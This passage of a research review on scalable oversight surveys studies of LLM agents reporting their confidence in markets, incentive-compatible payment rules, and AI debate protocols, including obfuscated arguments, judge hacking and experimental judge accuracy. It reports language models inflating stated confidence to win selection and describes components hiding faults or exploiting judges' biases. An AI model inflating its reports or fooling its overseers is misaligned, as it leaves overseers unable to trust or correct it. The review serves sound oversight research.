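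Overconfidence did more harm when the models competed with one another. In a separate trial with 50 tasks, Gemini's aggressive bids won it tasks that other models were better suited to. The market solved 23 tasks, compared with 27 when a central language model assigned tasks to the same workers. But the same market had solved 29 in an earlier run, so the difference between 23 and 27 may be due to chance.

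Telling the models about their past success rates and typical errors raised their average stated chance of success from 72.7 to 80.6 per cent, close to the actual rate of 79.0 per cent. But their average auction profit barely changed, from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. A model with an accurate average estimate may still be unable to predict which tasks it will fail, and a market needs those predictions to assign each task well.

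### Do models inflate their confidence when it pays?

In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated honest error from strategic inflation by asking models for their confidence more than once. In the October study, six agents each proposed material to answer a web-search query, and the system could use only two of the proposals. The researchers kept each agent's proposal, evidence and initial confidence fixed, then asked for its confidence again under different payoffs.

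When the agents learned that selection brought a benefit, their stated confidence was on average 0.218 higher than after a neutral request to state it again. Of the agents whose initial confidence was too low for selection, 95.8 per cent reported enough confidence to pass the cutoff. Their evidence hadn't changed, so the benefit probably caused the increase.

A common remedy is a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting its true belief. Zhou and colleagues used the Brier score, in which overstating a probability by *d* costs *d*² on average. But if selection is worth *b*, and the score has a weight of η, overstatement still pays whenever

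*b* > η*d*².

Suppose a component estimates its chance at 0.60, the cutoff is 0.65, and selection is worth 0.1. With a weight of 1, reporting 0.66 lowers its expected score by only 0.0036. A heavier weight reduces the incentive to exaggerate but can't remove it, because a component just below the cutoff needs to exaggerate only slightly. In the experiment, adding the score cut the average inflation to 0.070, but 51.6 per cent of the agents below the cutoff still crossed it.

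In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) studied an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whatever the result. They told gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that its chance of success was either 85 or 15 per cent and let it report either figure. The user would gain from delegating only if the chance was above 60 per cent. Across about 4,000 queries, the model reported the higher figure on 56 per cent of the tasks for which it had been told the lower one.

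The prompt instructed the model to maximise its payoff and described it as a strategic agent whose report need not match the truth. The result therefore shows what the model does when its instructions permit it to inflate its report, and is weak evidence about how often it would do so without that permission.

Reputation gives such an agent some reason for restraint, since it may lose future work if it fails. But Arghal and colleagues prove that complete honesty can't be an equilibrium in their two-round game. If the user believed all agents were honest, a failure would look like bad luck, so an agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation.

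The model also answered real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.096 outside the game and by 0.192 inside it, so about half of the overconfidence was present without the incentive. Its reports were also less useful inside the game for telling right answers from wrong ones. Average confidence was 0.285 higher on correct answers than on incorrect ones outside the game, but 0.139 higher inside it.

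Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who believed every report in the first experiment would lose 68 per cent of the gains from delegation. Even a user who knew exactly how the agent reported could recover only 29 per cent of that loss. The agent gives the same answer for many easy and hard tasks, so no correction to its reports can separate them. In the earlier model of influence, by contrast, an overseer who knew the expected inflation could subtract it and learn a component's merit.

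Paying for results would change the agent's incentive. In the first experiment, a successful task is worth 1 to the user, who could do the work alone for a net gain of 0.5. If the agent paid 0.6 for each task and received 1 for each success, it would gain 0.25 on average from an easy task and lose 0.45 on average from a hard one, so it would have reason to accept only easy tasks. The user would get 0.6 whether the agent succeeded or failed.

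### Do models respond to better incentives?

Zhou and colleagues propose a rule that removes the benefit of selection from a component's total payoff. It also charges a component for displacing others, much as the winner in the example pays the loser's declared surplus. The rule rewards verified success and adds the Brier score. To save money, the overseer checks only a random sample of results and scales up the payments for those. If it checks 30 per cent, it divides each payment by 0.3, so the average is the same as if it had checked everything.

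They tested this rule and a simpler one that removes the benefit of selection and adds the score. For both rules, a calculator showed each agent its expected payoff from every possible report.

| Rule | Low-confidence agents that crossed the cutoff | Same selection as with the initial confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 75.3% | 0.0% |
| Score, with benefit removed | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Full audited rule | 0.8% | 85.5% |

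The calculator made the agents' task much easier, because they could just choose the report with the highest payoff. The researchers didn't test the full rule on language models without the calculator. The simpler rule also reproduced the intended selection more often than the full rule, although in simulations the full rule was more robust when agents miscalculated their payoffs.

Both rules require the overseer to know how much a component values being selected. In a simulation where the overseer's estimate of this value was wrong by 5 per cent, the full rule reproduced the intended selection only 46.5 per cent of the time, and the simpler rule about 15 per cent. An overseer who sets the reward in training may know the value, but one who buys models from outside suppliers probably won't.

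Models also don't always pursue a payoff competently. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, September 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers posted prices for a single good, each knowing only the highest price they could pay or the lowest they could accept. In theory, they should make six trades per round at $2.00. Smith's human traders came close to this within five rounds.

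| Traders | Spread of prices around $2.00 in round 5 | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 3.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.1% | 72% |

Each model's figures are averages of ten runs. GPT-5.4 traders often raised or lowered their offers by one cent at a time until the round ended, and so missed profitable trades. Longer rounds might have helped. The experiment tested bargaining rather than reports of ability, but it is relevant because payment by results also works only if components act in their own interest, which these traders often failed to do.

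Models did better when they had to submit only one report. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, asked models to rank schools, nurseries or employers under several allocation rules. Under two rules that make honesty the best strategy, the models reported their preferences truthfully almost 100 per cent of the time in most settings. People were less truthful in comparable experiments on one of these rules. But under a third rule that also makes honesty the best strategy, Gemini 2.5 Flash was typically truthful only 70 to 90 per cent of the time. An overseer therefore can't assume that models will be truthful just because a rule rewards honesty.

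### What if nobody can check the result?

When the overseer can't see whether a task succeeded, she can pay according to an evaluator's verdict. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) analyses this version of Porter and colleagues' rule. Each component's best bid then depends on its chance of satisfying the evaluator, which may differ from its chance of doing the task correctly.

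Suppose B succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, but writes so persuasively that the evaluator accepts 90 per cent of its work. Its true surplus is 4 − 3 = 1, but it can honestly bid 9 − 3 = 6, based on its chance of acceptance. It beats A's bid of 5 and expects a profit of 1. The task goes to the worse component, even though the rule worked as designed and B predicted its payment accurately.

Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the surplus that such errors can destroy:

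expected loss ≤ 2*VL*(*E* + *P*).

*V* is the value of the task, *E* measures the evaluator's errors, and *P* measures the components' errors in predicting the evaluator. *L* is the maximum rate at which a component's chance of success can change with its underlying score. With a standard logistic curve, *L* is 1/4, so the limit for a task worth 10 is 5(*E* + *P*). An evaluator error of 1 could raise a component's chance of acceptance from 50 to 73 per cent, and would alone allow a loss of 5, which is A's entire surplus. The guarantee is therefore useful only when errors are small.

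The model also assumes that the evaluator's errors follow the same pattern for every component. This assumption fails for the persuasive B, because the evaluator overrates B but judges A correctly.

In experiments on six sets of questions, the auction offered a better balance of cost and quality than five central routers. Its performance also fell less than that of the other methods when a language model judged the answers imperfectly. However, the bids came from small networks trained to predict whether each model would answer correctly, so the experiments didn't test whether language models bid honestly.

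Many safety questions are hard to check in this way, such as whether a program contains a hidden backdoor or whether a model will behave well after its release. A failure might appear years later or go unnoticed. If an overseer rewards a component for every program in which an evaluator finds no fault, the component can get as much reward by hiding faults as by avoiding them.

Random audits can help if a reliable check exists but is too resource-intensive to use every time, but they make payments much less predictable. When Zhou and colleagues simulated audits of 10 per cent of results, the variance of the payments was 15 to 30 times as high as with full checking, and about half the rounds had no audit. The component also mustn't know in advance which results the overseer will audit, or it could be honest only about those.

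Truthful reports about the risk of rare disasters are difficult to get even with perfect checks. Suppose a component estimates that its program has a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm, but reports 0.1 per cent. Under the Brier score, this tenfold understatement raises its average penalty by only 0.000081. The overseer could instead charge the component for the full harm if it occurs, but a component that can lose no more than its balance, or its place in the system, has little incentive to account for harm beyond that loss.

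## Why might two opposed advocates inform a judge better than one neutral adviser?

An overseer who can't check a component's work herself can ask one neutral adviser to look for evidence on both sides, or appoint two advocates to argue opposite sides. Courts in many countries rely on advocates, although everyone knows they are biased. Economists have worked out when using advocates makes sense for people, and AI researchers have developed a separate theory of debate between models.

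### Why a neutral adviser may stop looking

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) starts from the difficulty of paying for advice. Suppose a company can expand a factory, close it or leave it alone. It should expand or close the factory if it has evidence only for that choice, and leave it alone if it has evidence for both or neither. The company can't see how hard an adviser searches for evidence, and it can link pay only to the decision it makes.

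If the company paid a neutral adviser a bonus for leaving the factory alone, the adviser could earn it by doing nothing, so the bonus has to depend on the company making a change. But when the adviser finds evidence on both sides, the findings cancel out and the company leaves the factory alone, so the adviser earns no more than one who found nothing.

Suppose each search costs the adviser 1 and has a 0.4 chance of finding evidence. One search leads to a change with probability 0.4. Two searches lead to a change only if exactly one succeeds, with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The second search raises the probability of a change by only 0.08, so the bonus must be at least 1/0.08 = 12.5 to make that search worthwhile. The adviser then earns 6 on average for two searches that cost 2 in total.

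Now suppose one advocate looks for evidence for expansion and earns a bonus if the company expands, while another does the same for closure. Each earns the bonus with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so a bonus of 1/0.24, or about 4.17, is enough. Together they earn 2 on average, which just covers their costs.

| Chance that a search succeeds | Average pay of a neutral adviser | Average pay of two advocates |
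|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 3.50 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 6.00 | 2 |
| 0.5 or more | no bonus works | 2 |

Two advocates lose their advantage if the company can pay for evidence directly. A neutral adviser who received 2.5 for each piece of evidence would make both searches and earn 2 on average.

AI components earn no wages, so the saving matters little, but the same arithmetic should apply to training. If a component receives a reward of 1 whenever the overseer makes a change, a second search adds 0.08 to a neutral component's average reward, while an advocate's search adds 0.24 to its own. Training would therefore reinforce the advocates' searching more strongly. If searches succeeded more than half the time, training would teach the neutral component to skip the second search.

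Dewatripont and Tirole also consider the case where advisers can hide evidence. A neutral adviser who has found evidence on both sides can hide the evidence for one side and collect the bonus. In the example, this would happen 16 per cent of the time, and the company would change a factory it should have left alone. An advocate has no reason to hide evidence for his own side. He would hide any he found for the other side, but the other advocate is looking for that evidence.

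### When does competition bring out the truth?

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts study people who can withhold evidence but can't forge it. Suppose a seller has a certificate that rates a machine from 1 to 10. A buyer who knows about the certificate should assume the worst if the seller won't show it. A seller whose machine is rated 10 will therefore show the certificate. A seller whose machine is rated 9 will too, so that the buyer doesn't mistake it for a worse one, and so on down the scale.

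This works even with only one biased party, but only if the buyer knows what the seller could have shown. A judge who has never heard of a kind of software fault won't become suspicious when nobody mentions it. Opposed parties can make up for this ignorance. If the judge is about to make a mistake, whoever would lose by it can produce the evidence that corrects it. The parties must have that evidence, and at least one must prefer the right decision to the mistake. Two contractors who would both profit from an unnecessarily large project have no reason to correct an overestimate of its size.

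Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, study advisers who choose what information to gather and reveal. They show that more competition among them can't reduce what the decision-maker learns if each adviser, acting alone, can bring about any outcome that is more informative. Without this condition, competition can leave the decision-maker worse off.

Suppose a product has a 40 per cent chance of being good. A buyer gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one, so she buys only if the chance that it is good is at least 50 per cent. A sales agent has a perfect test, and he runs it because she won't buy otherwise. She then buys only if the product is good, so she gains 0.4 on average.

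A second sales agent then offers a weaker test, which all good products and 60 per cent of bad ones pass. A pass raises the chance that the product is good to 53 per cent, so the buyer buys whenever the product passes, which happens 76 per cent of the time. The first agent stops running the perfect test because it would cut the chance of a sale to 40 per cent. The buyer's average gain falls from 0.4 to 0.04. An opponent of the sale with access to the perfect test would have run it, so advisers' goals can matter more than their number.

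Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, ask how far an adviser who shares a decision-maker's goals should disagree with her about the facts. An adviser who disagrees searches harder, partly because he expects the evidence to persuade her and partly because he knows she'll draw an unfavourable conclusion if he reports nothing. But he also hides more of what he finds, because more of it would move her away from his view. Che and Kartik conclude that some disagreement is better than none. Their argument supports using a critic that doubts the proposer's answer, though the overseer may need the proposer to supply the evidence that the critic leaves out.

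### How does AI debate work?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the modern proposal for AI debate. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information. The game is constant-sum, but the models, unlike lawyers, choose what to argue for and may even give the same answer. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

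Suppose Alice is asked how many prime numbers there are below a million. The right answer is 78,498, but she says 78,500. The judge can't count them all, so the rules make Alice divide her claim into smaller ones. She says that 41,538 of the primes are below 500,000 and 36,962 are above. Bob knows the second figure is wrong, so he challenges it, and Alice has to divide that range in two. After about 20 divisions, they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge checks it and Bob wins.

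A debate like this is recursive, because each challenged claim becomes the subject of a smaller debate. If Alice had told the truth, she could have answered every challenge with more true claims. But a false total must include at least one false part, so a single false step should be enough for her to lose. The debate stays short because the judge follows only one of the argument's million branches.

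The judge therefore has to rule against an argument with one false step, even if the rest is convincing. Irving and colleagues worry that people will find this rule unnatural. The rule also doesn't suit an argument that combines many pieces of weak evidence, any of which could be wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated that confidence.

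It also helps if debaters can't change their story. In an early experiment, models revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that couldn't see the rest. The honest side won 88.9 per cent of the time when the liar had to name a digit in advance, but 74.4 per cent when it didn't. Ambiguous language creates a similar problem, because a debater can decide later what a statement meant. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano proposed a remedy that the UK's AI Security Institute describes as cross-examination. A copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate can explain what a statement meant without knowing how the argument developed.

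### How much could a judge decide?

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. A judge working alone can solve only problems she can work out fairly quickly. With one adviser, she can also solve problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check, such as a large sudoku. Each round of argument and reply between opposed advocates lets her solve harder problems.

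Irving and colleagues show that debate can in principle settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomically long time. For example, in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves, two models could settle who should win from a given position by playing the game out. The judge would only have to check the rules and count the score.

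The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues treat it as an analogy rather than a prediction. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the side with the right answer can expect to do better even with limited computation. But the debaters have to write out a complete argument that a human could check. For a large program, this would mean explaining why every part of the code works.

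A judge might still need to read only a little of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, describe a method in which Alice writes down the result of every step in the calculation that decides the debate. Bob then points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and its two inputs. If the calculation has *m* steps, she reads about

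log₂ *m* + 3

bits. This is 23 bits for a million steps and only 43 for a million million. Every problem that debate can settle efficiently needs only a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the size of the input. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge can't manage with fewer than log₂ *n*, or about 20 for an input of a million bits.

The result is about how many bits the judge reads, not how long she needs to understand them, so it doesn't mean that she could settle any question in a few minutes. It also assumes that Bob can always find the wrong step, however long that takes.

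### What if nobody can find the false step?

Knowing that an argument is wrong is sometimes much easier than finding the mistake, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. Researchers call it the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020 after it arose in practice debates.

Suppose Alice, debating Bob, claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these ten claims is false, but neither has a practical way to tell which. If Bob picks a range to challenge and Alice divides it into ten again, for five rounds in total, he has a one in 100,000 chance of guessing his way to the false step.

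Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) offer a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, first published in 2025. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. Alice chooses a part to examine further and bets that Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. His estimates for the next, smaller parts settle the bet, and human judgement settles the last bet. Alice wins or loses in proportion to the size of the error.

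In the example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and give each a 90 per cent chance of containing none. If Alice bets that 90 per cent is too low for one of the ranges, but can't tell the ranges apart, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so she breaks even on average. Bob no longer has to find the false part, because Alice can profit only by finding a mistake in his estimates.

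Bob also has to say how the ten ranges are related. If he treated them as independent, his estimates would imply a 35 per cent chance that none contained a factor (0.9 to the tenth power). This would contradict his earlier estimate that the number was certainly not prime, and Alice could profit from the inconsistency.

#### When a true argument loses

The same method can defeat a correct argument. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on ten true steps. Bob can dishonestly claim that exactly one is false and give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. His claim implies that the conclusion is certainly false, but each estimate is wrong by only 0.1, so Alice can win very little by exposing any one of them.

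To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable. If no part has more than a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion is wrong must be at most

ρ × ε,

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has a ρ of 10. Now suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that most do. To overturn her claim, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

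By the theorem, if Alice can answer every part of a stable argument correctly, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels of division. If she usually gives wrong answers, Bob can keep her average payoff close to zero. During training, an ordinary recursive debate with ten parts at each of five levels might need about 100,000 attempts before a guessing Bob caught one mistake. With a ρ of 4, the number is about 4⁵, or roughly 1,000.

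If an argument is unstable, Alice loses even if it is correct. The protocol therefore remains safe but becomes less useful, particularly for mathematical proofs, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check the mathematical parts and leave the rest to debate.

The 2025 version defined stability using the chance that one part is true given the others, and the main theorem didn't hold under that definition. The July 2026 version uses each part's own chance of being true, as above.

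The guarantee also requires Alice to be able to answer every smaller question that might come up, and it applies to her average payoff, not to every debate. Bob's computation may increase very quickly with the number of parts, *q*, because the theorem's limit on it includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), about a billion for ten parts. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but it uses the right answers to construct him, so it doesn't show that training would find one. UK AISI's list of research problems describes the protocol as untested in practice.

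### What do both theories take for granted?

In economists' models, advocates can hide evidence but usually can't invent it, and AI debaters must eventually reach something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues give the example of two models arguing over whether a coin landed on heads. If nobody ever reveals the coin, the judge will learn nothing, however long the models argue. Debate is therefore no better than payment by results for questions that nobody can check.

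The two advocates also need similar abilities. Suppose there is evidence both for expanding the factory and for closing it, so the company should leave it alone. The company chooses wrongly if only one advocate finds the evidence for his side. If each has a 60 per cent chance of finding it, the company wrongly expands the factory 24 per cent of the time and wrongly closes it another 24 per cent. If the chances are 90 and 30 per cent, it wrongly follows the stronger advocate 63 per cent of the time and the weaker one 3 per cent.

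Two copies of one model have the same overall ability, but they aren't evenly matched if one has a harder job, as when Alice only has to hide a factor and Bob has to find it. Prover-estimator debate deals with this by giving Bob an easier job.

### What if the judge makes systematic mistakes?

Both theories require a judge who can recognise good evidence. As in training, the judge's systematic mistakes do more harm than random ones, because a debater can choose arguments that trigger them.

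Suppose Alice makes a correct argument with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and Bob dishonestly challenges one. The judge wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the steps. If the judge's mistakes are random, Bob wins 1 per cent of the time. If the judge always rejects the same ten steps and Bob knows which they are, he can challenge one of those and win every time. If Alice is the dishonest one, she can put a false step where the judge will accept it.

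Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) warn in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) describes how debaters could steer arguments towards the judge's blind spots. Prover-estimator debate doesn't remove this danger, because it still depends on human judgement in the last round.

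There is some evidence that judges have such blind spots. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that tactics such as jargon and padding moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained to debate will exploit their judge unless designers restrict them.

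Better debaters may not make up for a judge's mistakes. Irving suggests imagining that the judge could examine every branch of an argument instead of just one. If her mistakes would still lead her to a harmful conclusion, debate can't be relied on to correct them, because it is only a faster way of doing the same thing. In his 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, he looks for protocols that tolerate some of these mistakes. Stable arguments might help, since ten wrong verdicts among 1,000 would rarely change a conclusion that depended on the majority. But they wouldn't help if a bias affected most of the verdicts.

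Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. If seven jurors are each right 70 per cent of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right about 87 per cent of the time. But on a question that exploits a shared bias, each juror might be right only 30 per cent of the time, and the majority would be right about 13 per cent of the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found no significant gain from increasing panels of language-model judges from three to seven.

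Irving is particularly concerned about debates over AI safety research itself, because people like to believe that a new safety method will work. A jury of safety researchers might well share that hope.

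## Does debate help a weaker judge find the right answer?

Most debate experiments prompt models to argue rather than train them to win. They measure how often a judge reaches the right verdict after reading the arguments. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it.

Early gains appeared mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people argued about short stories the judges hadn't read. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy, but debate had no advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate between models did help. Human judges were right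 88 per cent of the time with debate, 78 per cent with consultancy and 60 per cent without help. For model judges, the figures were 76, 54 and 48 per cent. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested nine tasks, including mathematics and logic. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all of them, but debate clearly beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters had an article the judge couldn't see. Even then, judges did better if they read the article themselves.

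These results don't show whether debate helps a judge to assess an argument or just supplies missing facts.

### What if the judge can see everything?

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on tasks where the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. Besides their programming problems, they used 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from examples and applying it to a new grid. In the consultancies, the proposer defended the same answer as in the debates, but without a critic. The critic in the debates was free to agree, so neither the proposer nor the critic had to argue for an answer it judged wrong.

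The researchers scored the judges with a measure called macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge that approves everything. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right and a judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 75 per cent, although it has caught no mistakes. Macro-F1 gives separate scores for right and wrong answers and averages them. Each score is

2*a* ÷ (2*a* + *e*),

where *a* is the number of answers of that kind that the judge labelled correctly and *e* is its total number of errors. This judge scores 150/175, or 0.86, on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

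Debate improved the score for three of the five pairs of models. The table also shows how often, in a reviewed sample of its responses, the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
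| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two differences are small enough to be due to chance. The first gain depends partly on the judge's instructions, which were to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to check the answer with a worked example. With simpler instructions, the judge did much better in consultancies and only slightly better in debates, so the gain fell to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider this lower figure more reliable.

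#### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks what the critic says.

A critic helps only if it is better than the judge at classifying answers. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this. It wasn't enough for the critic to be better at checking answers than at producing them, because that was true in all five pairs.

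The researchers also tested this condition by giving the first pair's transcripts to a stronger judge, the same model as the debaters. It scored 0.805 after consultancies, compared with 0.692 for the original judge, but only 0.837 after debates, compared with 0.833. The gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge could find more of the mistakes without a critic.

The clearest example of the need for checking is gpt-oss-20B. When this judge saw a critic's objection, it mostly stopped working through the problem and summarised what each side had said. The critic didn't lower its score, but didn't improve it either.

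These conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from only five pairs, and the two that didn't benefit met neither condition. So the experiment can't show whether a judge that checks carefully would benefit from a critic no better than itself, or whether an excellent critic could help a judge that checks nothing.

#### One critique was enough

For the three pairs that benefited, almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. In the first pair, the judge scored 0.846 after reading only the proposer's answer and this statement, and 0.833 after a full debate. Across the three pairs, the judge reached the same verdict from the short and full versions 94 to 99 per cent of the time. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round of argument and three. Rebuttals may be more useful in training, where Kenton and colleagues found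 in 2026 that they helped a weak judge.

The critic's objection seems to matter more than the extra computation. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic with a second consultant, who wrote and defended another answer, the judge's score didn't improve significantly in one pair and fell by 5.6 points in another.

Debate mainly made judges less likely to approve wrong answers. In the pairs that benefited, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers than they did with consultancy, and rejected about the same share of right answers. This is useful in training, where approving a wrong answer rewards a model for a mistake. A critic can also lead an overly strict judge to accept more answers. Opus 4.5 rejected many right answers when it saw only the answer, and the critic's first statement raised its acceptance rate by 33 percentage points for right answers and 8.5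 for wrong ones.

### Does debate correct people's beliefs?

Human judges often have an opinion before they hear any arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. The participants judged specific factual claims before and after hearing from GPT-4o, which could cite sources. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate, which used two copies of the model, and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy, which used one.

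The consultant talked judges out of a wrong answer 75 per cent of the time, but also out of a right one 51 per cent of the time. Debate best protected judges with mainstream views, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of debates, compared with 22.9 per cent of consultancies. For sceptics, the advantage of debate over consultancy was not statistically significant.

Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and artificial embryos, for an experiment with 507 people. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers. In one, they debated whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded early research into them (it banned them). About half the judges began with a true belief about the general subject and half with a false one.

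Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after. The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but the judges who saw a debate began with an unusually low score. Each of the experiment's five conditions had only about 100 people, so chance could explain the 9-point difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy. Random guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6 per cent is still a poor score for an overseer.

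### Do model judges benefit too?

The same debates had mixed effects on model judges:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma, a small open-weight model, were statistically significant. Gemma could answer most of the questions correctly on its own, but after reading the debates it did no better than chance.

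The researchers also used prompts to give models a true or false belief about each subject. Among judges with a false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. The researchers told the judges to answer from the assigned point of view, but to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. These results may therefore reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions more than how well debate corrects real beliefs.

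### Are several judges better than one?

People judged more accurately by voting than by talking. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into group votes, accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Under this rule, one judge with a confidence of 90 out of 100 outvotes two with a confidence of 40 each.

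Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. People who talked in small groups after the debate were right 63.0 per cent of the time before the discussion and 62.2 per cent afterwards. Discussion between one person and two models did not significantly improve accuracy either.

Panels of models gained less, and neither kind of voting improved their accuracy significantly. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Accuracy fell even for panels in which most judges had begun with a true belief, from 92.6 to 81.9 per cent.

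Discussion did raise the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from different models, from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. In panels of seven copies of Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personas, so the benefit may not come only from using different models. The results are still a reason not to build a panel from copies of one model.

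### Can a debater exploit the judge's biases?

Liu and colleagues tested whether a debater could win through style alone. They generated debates about four detective stories, with one model accusing the culprit and another accusing an innocent suspect. In some debates, one side used a tactic meant to exploit a known bias. That side might pad its case with extra detail, use technical jargon, rely on a logical fallacy, or keep returning to the facts it presented first. The truthful side used the tactic in half of these debates and the other side used it in the rest, so the researchers could separate the tactic's effect from the effect of being right. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

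Judges sided with the debater who used a tactic about 59 per cent of the time. They chose the first speaker in 66.9 per cent of cases when that speaker used a tactic and in 49.7 per cent when the second speaker did. Liu and colleagues report half of this difference, a shift of 8.6 points. When neither speaker used a tactic, 70.8 per cent of judges chose the first speaker, so the tactics seem to have helped mainly the second speaker. But only 72 people judged these debates, too few to be confident about this.

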